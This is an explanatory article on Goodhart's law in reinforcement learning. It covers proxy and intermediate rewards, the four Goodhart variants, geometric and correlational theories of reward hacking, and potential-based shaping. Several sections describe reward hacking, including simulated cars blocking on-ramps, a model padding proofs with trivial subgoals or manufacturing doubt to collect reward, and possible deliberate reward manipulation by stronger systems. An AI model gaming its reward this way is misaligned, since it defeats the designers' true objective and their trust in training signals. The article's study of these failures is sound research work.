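# Goodhart's law in intermediate rewards for reinforcement learning, and training schedules that shift weight to the final answer

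## Intermediate rewards, final answers and Goodhart's law

In reinforcement learning, a computer program acts, receives a numerical reward for what it did, and adjusts itself to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Engineers use it for robots and game players and, more recently, to train large language models to solve mathematical problems and write code. Many of these tasks are long, and only the end result is easy to check, so designers often add intermediate rewards for signs of progress. These can speed up learning a great deal, but the program may learn to earn them without producing a correct result. The usual name for this problem is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once someone optimises it. Researchers have tried two main remedies. One is to reward several different signs of progress at once, and the other is to shrink the intermediate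 rewards during training until only the final result counts.

### Learning from the final answer alone

Suppose a language model has to prove a theorem in ten steps. Its policy, here a neural network, is the rule it uses to choose the next token (a word or piece of a word). Each attempt earns a return, which is the sum of its rewards. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Zhang, 2025) gives the standard form, in which a reward that arrives *t* steps from now is multiplied by γ^*t*, where γ is a number between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. Training pushes the policy toward a higher expected return. The simplest reward is an outcome reward, which is 1 if the finished proof is correct and 0 otherwise.

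Suppose the untrained model gets each step right with probability 0.5, and one wrong step ruins the proof. All ten steps then succeed with probability 0.5^10, or 1 in 1,024. The model writes about a thousand proofs for every one that earns a reward, and every failed proof receives zero, whether the error was in the first line or the last. Even a successful proof does not show which steps mattered. Working out which choices earned or lost the reward is called credit assignment, and Zhang notes that it is particularly difficult when the reward comes only at the end.

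The same arithmetic explains why a second training signal helps so much early on. A policy that gets each step right with probability 0.8 gets the whole proof right about once in nine attempts, and at 0.9 about once in three. Once the second signal has brought the policy to that level, the policy earns the outcome reward often enough to learn from that reward alone.

Much of the recent work on language models uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question, the policy writes a group of answers, 64 of them in that paper. A scorer gives each answer a reward, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, applies to every token of the answer. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less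 likely, but the algorithm caps the size of each update and penalises drift away from a reference model. If one answer in a group of 16 is correct, it gets an advantage of about +3.9 and each of the others gets about −0.26. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

For the ten-step proof, only about one in 64 groups of 16 attempts would contain a correct proof. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes groups with no correct attempt as a critical difficulty for training on final outcomes, and reports that DAPO, a later variant of GRPO, filters out the questions that no attempt solves. The hardest questions then drop out of training. GRPO with an outcome reward does not solve credit assignment either. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that it gives every step of an answer the same advantage, so the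 update discourages a sound lemma in a failed proof along with the mistake that made the proof fail.

Outcome reward can still work. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used GRPO to train a model called R1-Zero with simple rules that rewarded only correct answers and placing the reasoning between the required tags. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But the model already solved nearly one problem in six at the start, and training took 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, or more than five million answers. Outcome reward can work well when the policy already succeeds occasionally and attempts take little compute. It is much less suited to a policy that starts with a success rate of 1 in 1,024.

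### Signals of progress, and a formula for combining them

Three kinds of intermediate signal are common. Goal distance measures how far the current state is from the desired one, for example by counting the subgoals still unproved. Information gain measures how much one step changes a belief, such as how much the probability the model assigns to the right answer rises after it writes a lemma. A coherence reward is higher for reasoning that is fluent, self-consistent or in agreement with other attempts at the same question. Each is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the true objective, which here is a correct proof.

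A designer who uses several proxies along with the outcome reward can write the total for one attempt as

R(k) = w₀(k) · C + w₁(k) · P₁ + w₂(k) · P₂ + … + wₙ(k) · Pₙ

where C is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, P₁ to Pₙ are the amounts that the attempt collects from each proxy, and the w's are weights. The letter k counts training updates, so every weight may change as training goes on. With w₁ to wₙ at zero, only the outcome reward remains.

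R1-Zero's training is a small example, with two reward terms of equal and constant weight. For its successor, R1, DeepSeek-AI added a term for the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language, because R1-Zero had mixed English and Chinese. This proxy looked harmless and made the reasoning easier to read, but performance fell slightly. The weights in R1's training also changed over time. In the second stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-AI used a learned model of human preferences only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because it had found that more steps with this signal may lead to reward hacking, which means gaining proxy reward in a way that does not serve the true objective.

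### How much denser rewards help

Rewards are dense if they come at many steps and sparse if they come rarely. Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, compared reward densities on TextWorld, a text adventure in which the player completes a quest by typing commands to move between rooms and handle objects. They trained Qwen-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model, on 3,000 games at each of three densities. The sparse version rewarded only task completion, about once every ten steps. The denser versions also rewarded intermediate steps of the quest.

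They ran each version under two learning algorithms. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second network to predict future reward and uses the predictions to score individual tokens. RLOO has no such network and compares each attempt's reward with the average reward of the others. The table gives the share of 100 held-out games that the model completed.

| Steps per reward | PPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|
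| No training | 29% | 29% |
| 10.22 (sparse) | 41% | 35% |
| 2.89 | 29% | 55% |
| 1.17 | 58% | 55% |

The densest reward beat the sparse one under both algorithms, by 17 points with PPO and 20 with RLOO. The middle density gave RLOO its full gain but PPO none. Wang and Ammanabrolu conclude that designers should fit the density to the algorithm, and they warn that poorly designed intermediate rewards can add noise that misguides the agent. Each figure comes from 100 test games and has a sampling error of about five points, and the comparison covers one model on one family of simple games, so PPO's dip at the middle density may be partly chance. The rewards came from the game's own code, which registers real milestones in the quest, so the experiment is a fair test of density but has little bearing on what happens when the reward signal is wrong.

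Their second comparison, on real programming tasks from SWE-Gym, bears more directly on that question. The untrained model scored 4%. Training with GRPO and a reward only for passing the whole test suite raised the score to 4.2%, while a reward in proportion to the tests passed raised it to 22%. When the researchers replaced the real tests with tests written by another language model, the score reached only 7.2% or 9.3%, depending on which model wrote them. Partial credit thus helped far more when it was based on real tests. Wang and Ammanabrolu call the 22% a success rate, but they write in their description of the set-up that they report the share of tests passed on SWE-Gym. The best-performing reward was based on that same share, so the gain in fully solved tasks may be smaller.

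### Goodhart's law and its four variants

DeepSeek's papers give mixed evidence on whether a useful reward signal stays useful under heavy training. In *DeepSeekMath*, GRPO did better when a process reward model (a trained model that grades reasoning steps) scored each step than when only whole answers were scored. A year later, DeepSeek chose not to use trained reward models for R1-Zero's reasoning tasks, because it had observed that such models are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training.

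The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 article on monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In 1997, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised a shorter version: a measure that becomes a target is no longer a good measure. In reinforcement learning, the regularity is the link between the proxy and the true objective that the designer has seen in ordinary attempts, and training applies the pressure.

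*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a small example. An agent can be in a common state, at an instrumental goal (a useful stage on the way) or at the terminal goal, and the designer mistakenly gives a small reward for the instrumental goal itself. Reaching the terminal goal earns a large reward M, but the agent must then spend a very long time back in the common state. Staying at the instrumental goal earns M/20 per step on average, which adds up to more. Even a slight error in the reward can have this effect, because no policy can visit the terminal goal often. In the proof example, the equivalent is a model that keeps collecting rewards for useful-looking lemmas and never gets to the theorem.

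*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that can break the link between a proxy and a goal. These mechanisms often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart comes from measurement error. If the proxy equals the true value plus random noise, selecting the highest proxy values also selects partly for noise. For example, a designer might estimate information gain from a few sampled continuations of the proof, with noise that varies as much as the true gain. If both are normally distributed around zero, a step that scores 4 has an expected true gain of only 2. That is still higher than the expected gain of a step that scores 1, so this variant wastes effort without reversing progress. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as seemingly the easiest form to beat, since Bayesian statistics can correct the estimate, while Manheim and Garrabrant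 stress that it affects every inexact measure. These claims are compatible because the correction lowers the estimate from 4 to 2 but does not identify which high-scoring steps were merely lucky.

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation leads the policy to unusual outputs for which the earlier relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. For example, ordinary proofs that stay consistent from line to line may well be correct more often, but a text that restates one safe claim ten times is more consistent than any of them and proves nothing. A designer who studied only ordinary proofs would have had no warning of this. *Embedded Agency* describes this variant as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because the change comes sharply as the system scales up.

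Causal Goodhart occurs when a proxy is correlated with the goal but raising the proxy does not advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a trained scorer may rely on length, and optimising against that scorer then produces longer answers of the same quality. A reward per reasoning step has the same weakness. Manheim and Garrabrant also count direct manipulation of the metric as causal Goodhart, as when a teacher changes the grades. A model can likewise reduce the number of unproved subgoals by assuming one instead of proving it.

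The adversarial variant needs a second agent with aims of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect" in this variant. The name comes from a supposed episode in colonial India in which the British authorities paid for dead cobras, which gave people a reason to breed them. Similarly, if an information-gain reward counts every rise in confidence and does not penalize falls, the policy can first write something that makes the right answer look doubtful, then collect the reward for removing the doubt. The model can find this trick through enough trial and error, without planning it. Deliberate manipulation is also possible. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not expect it from the models of 2022, which were not capable enough, but warned that its results might not hold for stronger systems that could do it.

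### Two separate defences

The first remedy is to combine several proxies whose errors differ, so that a trick that raises one score does not raise the others. The more the errors differ, the more this helps. For example, a fluent, confident but wrong proof may score well on both a coherence reward and a process reward model, in which case adding the two scores will not expose it.

The second remedy is an annealing schedule, which changes the weights gradually over training. In the formula above, w₁ to wₙ start high, while the policy almost never completes a proof, and shrink toward zero as correct proofs become common enough to learn from. Manheim and Garrabrant observe that how much Goodhart effects matter depends on how strongly the proxy is optimised. The schedule phases out the proxies late in training, when the policy has become good at optimising whatever is rewarded.

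Combining proxies and scheduling their weights have separate origins, and a designer can use either without the other, for example by phasing out a single proxy or by keeping five at constant weights throughout training. Combining proxies is meant to reduce the error in the signal, while a schedule limits how long the policy can exploit that error during training. Both depend on a sound check of the final answer, C.

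## Why pressing on a proxy can lower the true objective

The loss from regressional Goodhart, the variant caused by random noise, is easy to calculate when a designer picks the best of several attempts by proxy score. Suppose a policy writes 100 candidate proofs and the designer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. True quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the proxy equals true quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. The best of the 100 proofs has an expected quality of about 2.5. The proof with the highest proxy score has an expected score of about 3.5, but on average half of that score is error, so its expected quality is about 1.8.

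The chosen proof falls 0.7 standard deviations short of the best available one but is still far better than a random pick. Selecting from more candidates keeps helping, and with 10,000 the expected quality of the chosen proof rises to 2.7. Under these assumptions, noise never causes expected quality to fall as selection increases.

The true objective declines only if errors account for nearly all of the highest scores. Suppose the scorer is exact except for a bug that affects one proof in 1,000, regardless of quality. The bug adds a random amount far larger than any real difference between proofs. The table shows the expected quality of the proof the designer keeps.

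| Candidates | Exact proxy | Normal error | Rare, huge error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

With 10 or 100 candidates, the buggy scorer does better than the noisy one, so a designer who compared the two on small samples would choose it. Among 10,000 candidates, some proofs almost certainly trigger the bug. One of them gets the top score, and it is no better than a proof picked at random.

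The bug acts like a heavy-tailed error, one whose extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. Normally distributed errors are light-tailed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) compares the two cases in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a model trained on people's judgements supplies the reward. RLHF usually includes a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's outputs have drifted from those of the base model. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed, the best policy reaches arbitrarily high true utility as the designer loosens the penalty. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward with no more true utility than the base model. They measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error, but they are concerned about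 future sources of reward because heavy-tailed distributions are common in real applications.

In these examples, heavy tails only bring quality back to average. Quality falls below its starting point only if the highest-scoring behaviour is worse than ordinary behaviour. This can happen when the proxy fails on behaviour the designer never examined, which is called extremal Goodhart. Reinforcement learning is more exposed to this than selection from a fixed pool, because each update moves the policy toward whatever scored well and the next attempts start from there.

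### Policies as points, rewards as directions

Optimizing a proxy can also lower the true objective when the proxy has no random error. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation for tasks with finitely many states and actions.

A policy's occupancy measure lists how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted by γ^*t*. It is a point in a space with one dimension for every state-action pair. The points for all policies fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to policies that never act at random. A policy's expected return is the sum of each frequency times the reward for that pair. Each reward function therefore corresponds to a direction in this space, and the return rises at a constant rate along it.

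The proxy and the true reward thus each have a direction, and Karwowski and colleagues measure the angle between them within the space that the polytope spans. If the angle is zero, both rewards rank all policies identically. If it is below 90°, a step in the proxy's direction also raises the true reward. The researchers expect most training algorithms to roughly follow the path along which the proxy rises fastest. Inside the polytope, that path is a straight line in the proxy's direction, so both rewards rise if the angle is below 90°.

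The path then reaches a face of the polytope, where some frequency has fallen to zero and cannot fall further. It has to turn and follow the face in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. The true reward may then keep rising or start to fall.

A single decision with three options shows how optimizing a proxy can start to lower the true objective. At each step of a proof, a model can write a new lemma, restate an earlier line or write nonsense. The true values of these options are 3, 1 and 0. A coherence reward scores them 1, 2 and 0, with restatement highest because it agrees perfectly with what came before. The model initially chooses each option a third of the time.

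| Stage | New lemma | Restatement | Nonsense | Coherence reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| At the boundary | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| End | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

At first the model replaces nonsense with restatements, which raises both rewards. Once no nonsense is left, it can raise the coherence reward further only by replacing lemmas with restatements, which lowers the true reward. The final policy is worse than the untrained one. The angle between the two rewards stays at about 71°, so the proxy is as accurate at the end as at the start, but the model has used up the changes that improve both rewards.

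In larger problems, the set of achievable policies has many faces, and the path of steepest ascent on the proxy may turn many times. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases from one segment of this path to the next. Late in training, the policy therefore changes a lot for small gains in proxy reward, and those changes are more likely to lower the true reward. A wider angle between the proxy and true rewards also makes a decline more likely.

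### How often decline occurred, and what it costs to stop early

Karwowski and colleagues measured how common this is in small artificial environments: grids, grids with a cliff, random networks of states, and trees. In each environment, they drew two random reward functions, took one as the true reward, and made a series of proxies by blending the two in different proportions. They then optimised each proxy with increasing pressure and recorded the true reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases.

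The 19.3% figure counts any fall in the true reward, however small, and depends on how the rewards were sampled. Designers don't build proxies by blending rewards at random, so the figure doesn't estimate the risk in a real project. The patterns in the results are more informative. Proxies at wider angles to the true reward led to larger and earlier falls, while agents that gave less weight to future rewards had smaller ones. The number of states made no significant difference.

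The same geometry gives a stopping rule. Suppose the designer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. Before each step, the designer divides the gain in proxy return by the distance the policy moves in the space of frequencies, and stops training once this ratio falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's reward vector, measured within the polytope's space. Training further would lower the return under at least one possible true reward within the angle θ. In the lemma example, the ratio halves at the boundary, so the rule stops training there for any θ above 30°. The true value is then 1.67, its peak on this path. A policy that always writes lemmas would score 3, but training on this proxy does not lead to it.

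The rule prevented a decline in every experiment, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the true reward, depending on the environment. The losses were uneven in the random networks, where the average was about 10% but the median was only about 0.1%. The rule loses reward because it guards against every possible true reward within the angle, and most of those would have kept rising. For instance, if the coherence reward in the lemma example had been exactly right, stopping at the boundary would have missed the gain from 1.67 to 2.00.

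The designer also has to know θ. Karwowski and colleagues warn that if the assumed bound is too low, the policy may in the worst case decline as much as it would with no stopping rule. Estimating the visit frequencies from sampled attempts can also be resource-intensive and noisy. Instead of stopping for good, they outline a procedure that pauses when the rule is triggered, obtains a more accurate reward and then continues. An annealing schedule follows a similar logic, but it usually runs on a timetable instead of a test of when the proxy has become dangerous.

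### No proxy is safe under every policy

The same geometric picture shows why a completely safe proxy is nearly impossible. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a pair of reward functions hackable if the two functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such policies exist, increasing the proxy return can never reduce the true return.

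They prove that when the policy may choose its actions with any probabilities, a pair of rewards is unhackable only in two uninteresting cases, when both rewards rank all policies identically or when one gives every policy the same return. This is because if two directions differ at all, some small step inside the polytope goes up along one and down along the other. The result also holds when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered, because those sets still leave room for small steps in every direction.

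The result changes if only a finite number of policies is possible. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that chooses whether to clean each of three equally valuable rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable, since it never gives a higher reward for a worse set of rooms. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. Roughly, a designer can leave things out as long as together they matter no more than any single thing included. Language models choose tokens with adjustable probabilities, so this exception offers them little protection.

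The theorem implies that adding several proxies to the outcome reward at constant weights creates a hackable objective unless the proxies leave the ranking of policies unchanged. However, Skalse and colleagues stress that their definition is strict, perhaps too strict, and that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. Training may never reach the two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite order. The definition also counts policies with low proxy reward and high true reward, which usually do no harm because training on the proxy is unlikely to find them.

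### Good proxies on familiar behaviour

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a definition closer to how designers work. It starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. A reward counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation, *r*, with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy achieves a lower true reward than the base policy. Under this definition, a reward unrelated to the goal is not a proxy, and a mediocre outcome does not count as hacking if it improves on the base policy.

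One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers. The true objective is to minimise total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed, which correlates with shorter commutes in normal traffic. During training, the self-driving cars learned to block the motorway's on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway moved freely and average speed rose, while the cars on the ramps stood still. The true reward fell from −2,280 under the base policy to −57,380.

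Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of pandemic policy and insulin dosing, in RLHF and in a small gridworld. In all five settings, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but the optimised policy earned less true reward than the base policy. These results don't show how often this happens in general, because several of the environments came from earlier work on reward hacking. The RLHF test used a larger reward model as a substitute for the true reward.

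Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the true improvement over the base policy:

true gain ≥ (1/*r*) · (proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) · χ²))

Both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy, and χ² (chi-squared divergence) measures how far the visited states and actions have moved from those of the base policy. With a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, the true gain is at least 0.5 if χ² is 1. If the policy moves further for the same proxy gain, so that χ² is 4, the bound falls to −0.25 and no longer guarantees improvement. A given proxy gain is therefore better evidence of real progress when the policy stays closer to the base policy.

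The theorem suggests adding a penalty on this divergence to the proxy reward. In the traffic simulator, the penalised policy scored −1,150 on the true reward, compared with −930 for a policy trained on it directly. RLHF usually penalises differences in the action chosen at each state instead. In the insulin simulator, that method failed to improve on the base policy, because slightly smaller doses at each step can together push blood glucose far outside the healthy range. These results use the best of several penalty strengths, selected by true reward. A designer who cannot measure the true reward would have to choose the strength without this comparison.

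### Does Goodhart's law concern approximation or generalisation?

John Wentworth's objection to the geometric account also rests on the idea that a proxy works on familiar behaviour and fails elsewhere. In the discussion of *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, a forum post that introduced the paper, he argued that Goodhart's law is about generalisation, not approximation. Suppose the proxy is always within ε of the true utility. It then underrates the best outcome by at most ε and overrates the outcome it ranks highest by at most ε, so maximising it loses at most 2ε of true utility. Serious failures need a proxy that is not even roughly right in some situations. One of his examples is the Soviet factories that were rewarded for the number of nails they made and produced huge quantities of tiny, useless ones. In his view, a theory that assumes a bound on the angle between the two rewards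 leaves out the central problem.

One of the paper's authors answered the objection by noting that the angle gives equal weight to every state-action pair, including pairs that ordinary policies almost never visit. A proxy that matches the true reward only on ordinary behaviour may therefore look accurate even though the angle between them is wide. The author accepted that many real cases are like this and that the quantities in the theory are hard to estimate. On this view, the results are mainly useful for training methods that can keep estimating the distance between the rewards as the policy changes.

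The reply shows that the theory can represent failures of generalisation, but it does not help a designer detect one. A designer can measure the correlation on ordinary attempts, but the stopping rule needs a bound on the angle, which also depends on unseen attempts. Wentworth's argument limits the final loss but does not rule out a decline along the way. In the lemma example, the proxy is wrong by at most 2, so the loss can be at most 4. The final policy is 2 below the best possible value, which is within that limit, but its value was clearly higher earlier.

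Another participant doubted that the geometry applies to language models, because training them is probably very different from moving directly through a space of visit frequencies. The experiments used small environments, so they cannot show whether the geometry applies to language models.

### Harmless errors, helpful errors and stalled learning

All these accounts compare policies by their rewards, but the learning algorithm also affects which policies training reaches and how quickly. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses policy gradient methods, which include PPO, RLOO and GRPO, and finds that a wrong reward may harm learning, make almost no difference or even speed it up.

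In the simplest version of the model, each possible answer has its own adjustable score, and a higher score makes the answer more likely. The score changes at a rate equal to the answer's current probability times its advantage, which here is its reward minus the policy's average reward. The score of a common answer with a moderately good reward can therefore rise much faster than that of a rare answer with the best reward.

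Suppose the best answer earns 1 and has a probability of 0.1%, a mediocre answer earns 0.8 and has a probability of 10%, and all other answers earn −1. The average reward is about −0.82. The mediocre answer's score grows about 90 times as fast as the best answer's. Once the mediocre answer has nearly all the probability, the average is close to 0.8. The best answer then beats the average by only 0.2 and is rarer than at the start, so learning almost stops. Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

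In that situation, giving the mediocre answer too low a reward can help. In simulations with the same three reward values, the policy stalled on the mediocre answer when that answer earned 0.8. When the answer earned −1 instead, the policy moved directly to the best answer.

The same mechanism can also make the policy stall on a bad but common answer that gets partial proxy reward, even though the correct answer earns the most. For example, a coherence reward might give fluent but wrong proofs 0.8 and correct proofs 1. This is not reward hacking, because a policy that fully maximised the proxy would write correct proofs, but the policy takes a very long time to get there. A designer who checked only whether the proxy ranks correct proofs above wrong ones would miss the problem.

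Other errors make little difference. If an answer's wrong reward is below the policy's initial average, training generally makes that answer less likely, so the error usually does no harm unless the answer was one of the best. Errors on answers that are very unlikely at the start also have little effect, because each answer's influence on training is proportional to its probability. This second result covers only a limited period of training, so it does not rule out the danger of rare, high-scoring exploits. The initial rarity it requires increases exponentially with the length of training, so an exploit that does not matter in a short run may matter in a long one.

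The theory assumes a simple type of policy, a single prompt and exact gradients, so Shang and colleagues also tested it on a language model, Qwen3-1.7B, trained with GRPO. Each prompt included two extra constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the other gave 1 only if the response met both. When the untrained model met one constraint much more often than the other, training with partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while training with the all-or-nothing reward could lead it to learn both. When the untrained model met the two constraints about equally often, both rewards tended to work well.

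The pattern has exceptions. In some cases where one constraint was much easier than the other, partial credit taught the model both quickly, even where the all-or-nothing reward failed. Partial credit was also far better in Wang and Ammanabrolu's programming experiment, where the untrained model did very poorly. Partial credit is most useful while the policy almost never succeeds completely, and it becomes risky once complete successes occur but partial ones are still much more common.

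## Goal distance, and paying for change instead of position

Distance to the goal is the most direct form of partial credit. For a robot, it can be the metres left to its destination, and for a program, the number of tests that still fail. These measures are easy to obtain because a designer who can recognise the goal can often also measure the distance to it. But rewarding a learner for moving closer can teach it to keep moving without arriving, and rewarding it for being close can lead it into a dead end.

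### How a distance reward pays for going in circles

Suppose a learner stands in a corridor five steps from the goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode (one complete attempt). The designer adds a bonus of 1 for every step toward the goal, with no penalty for a step away from it. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a learner that walks straight to the goal collects 4.9 in bonuses and 9.6 for arriving, or 14.5 in total. A learner that steps forward and back forever collects a bonus on every other step, for a discounted total of 50.3.

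The designer could raise the reward for arriving, but it would have to exceed about 47 before walking straight to the goal earned a higher return than the loop. With γ at 0.999, the loop's return is about 500, so the reward for arriving would have to increase by roughly another factor of ten.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a learner to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. Their first experiments rewarded riding toward the goal but did not punish riding away, so the learner rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell cited the bicycle in a 1999 paper on reward shaping, which means adding rewards to guide learning. They also described a soccer-playing robot that earned a bonus for touching the ball and learned to stay beside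 it and touch it as often as possible.

A language model that earns a point for each subgoal it proves could collect extra points by adding and proving trivial subgoals, such as 1 = 1. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which examines reward functions written by language models, warns that repeated bonuses can favour longer episodes or delayed endings. A bonus given only once per milestone cannot accumulate this way, but it can still change which attempts the learner prefers.

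### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell's remedy is to charge for steps back as well as paying for steps forward. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, which is higher for more promising states. A move from state *s* to state *s′* then earns an extra reward of

F(*s*, *s′*) = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

The learner receives the discounted potential of the state it enters minus the potential of the state it leaves. The Delta mechanism for process reward models likewise uses the difference between neighbouring steps' scores as the reward, instead of the scores themselves.

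Over a whole episode, almost all of these payments cancel. The first move earns γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀). The second earns γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁), and discounting multiplies it by γ, so its second part is −γΦ(*s*₁). This cancels the first part of the earlier payment. The same happens at every later step, and Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes the result for an episode of *N* steps as

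shaped return = original return + γ^*N* Φ(*s_N*) − Φ(*s*₀)

The learner cannot affect the starting state, so Φ(*s*₀) is the same for every policy. If the potential of the final state is zero, shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount and preserves their ranking. Potential-based shaping is therefore one of the few additions to a reward that are unhackable under Skalse and colleagues' theorem.

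Ng, Harada and Russell proved the result by a different route, which *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of seminar slides on their paper, goes through line by line. Let Q(*s*, *a*) be the expected return from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation, in which R is the reward for the move and E the average over possible next states:

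Q(*s*, *a*) = E[R + γ max Q(*s′*, *a′*)]

Subtracting Φ(*s*) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(*s′*) inside the brackets, gives

Q(*s*, *a*) − Φ(*s*) = E[R + F(*s*, *s′*) + γ max (Q(*s′*, *a′*) − Φ(*s′*))]

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped task, with Q − Φ in place of Q. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(*s*), so the best action stays the best. The same identity holds for the values of any fixed policy, so nearly optimal policies also remain nearly optimal.

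In the corridor, the designer can set Φ to minus the distance to the goal. A step from distance 5 to distance 4 then earns 1.04, and the step back loses 0.95. The table compares the total discounted extra reward for four ways of behaving. An agent that enters the pit ends the episode without reaching the goal.

| Behaviour | Bonus for steps closer | Potential-based shaping | Reward for arriving |
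|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to the goal | 4.9 | 5 | 9.6 |
| Step forward and back forever | 50.3 | 5 | 0 |
| Stand still forever | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Take one step forward, then jump into a pit | 1 | 5 | 0 |

Every behaviour now earns the same extra reward, and only the reward for arriving separates them.

### Why the potential must end at zero

This cancellation fails if an episode can end in a state with nonzero potential. Grześ gives an example with two end states, one that gives a reward of 0 on entry and one that gives 100. Suppose the designer assigns a potential of 1,000 to the worthless state, 10 to the valuable one and 0 to the state before them. Entering the worthless state then earns 1,000γ, while entering the valuable one earns 100 + 10γ, so the learner prefers the wrong state whenever γ is above about 0.1. If both end potentials are zero, the rewards return to 0 and 100.

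Grześ had earlier suggested cancelling the shaping reward only on the last move. That does not work, because the states just before the end can have the same difference in potential.

When a time limit ends an episode in a promising state, Grześ also sets that state's potential to zero for that episode, even if other episodes pass through the state with its usual potential. Omitting this correction matters less in long episodes, because discounting shrinks the potential term left at the end. For navigation episodes of at most 324 steps, *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) shows that shaping can change the difference between two policies' returns by at most 2γ^324 times the largest potential, or about 0.08 times that potential when γ is 0.99. Language-model training often uses no discounting, so the leftover term would keep its full size.

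Because the potential is zero at the end, a model that proves eight of ten subgoals and then runs out of tokens loses all the shaping reward it received for them. With γ at 1, a failed proof and a correct proof of the same theorem receive the same total from shaping. GRPO in its basic form compares only the totals of whole answers, so subtracting the group's average removes the shaping reward. Potential-based shaping can therefore help only an algorithm that uses the reward of each step separately. Designers who want partial credit to count in the total have to leave some potential at the end, and they lose the guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal policy.

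### The guarantee covers the best policy, not the learning

The theorem covers which policies are best, but not how quickly a learner finds them. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that a bad potential can make learning arbitrarily slow by steering exploration away from useful states.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains why. Q-learning keeps a table of estimated returns for every action in every state and updates it after each move. Wiewiora proves that adding a potential-based reward has the same effect as adding Φ to the table's starting values. Given the same experience, the two learners make identical updates and, under nearly all common rules for choosing actions, identical choices. A learner may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to reach the goal even once if its starting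 values are too low, but only polynomial time if they are too high, at least in environments without randomness.

The ideal potential is the best return achievable from each state. It makes every state's value zero in the shaped task, and the learner only has to look one step ahead. Designers usually have to estimate this potential. In one of Ng, Harada and Russell's gridworlds, a move went as intended with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise, so they estimated the number of moves left by dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8. In another, the learner had to collect four flags in order, and the potential depended on how many it already had.

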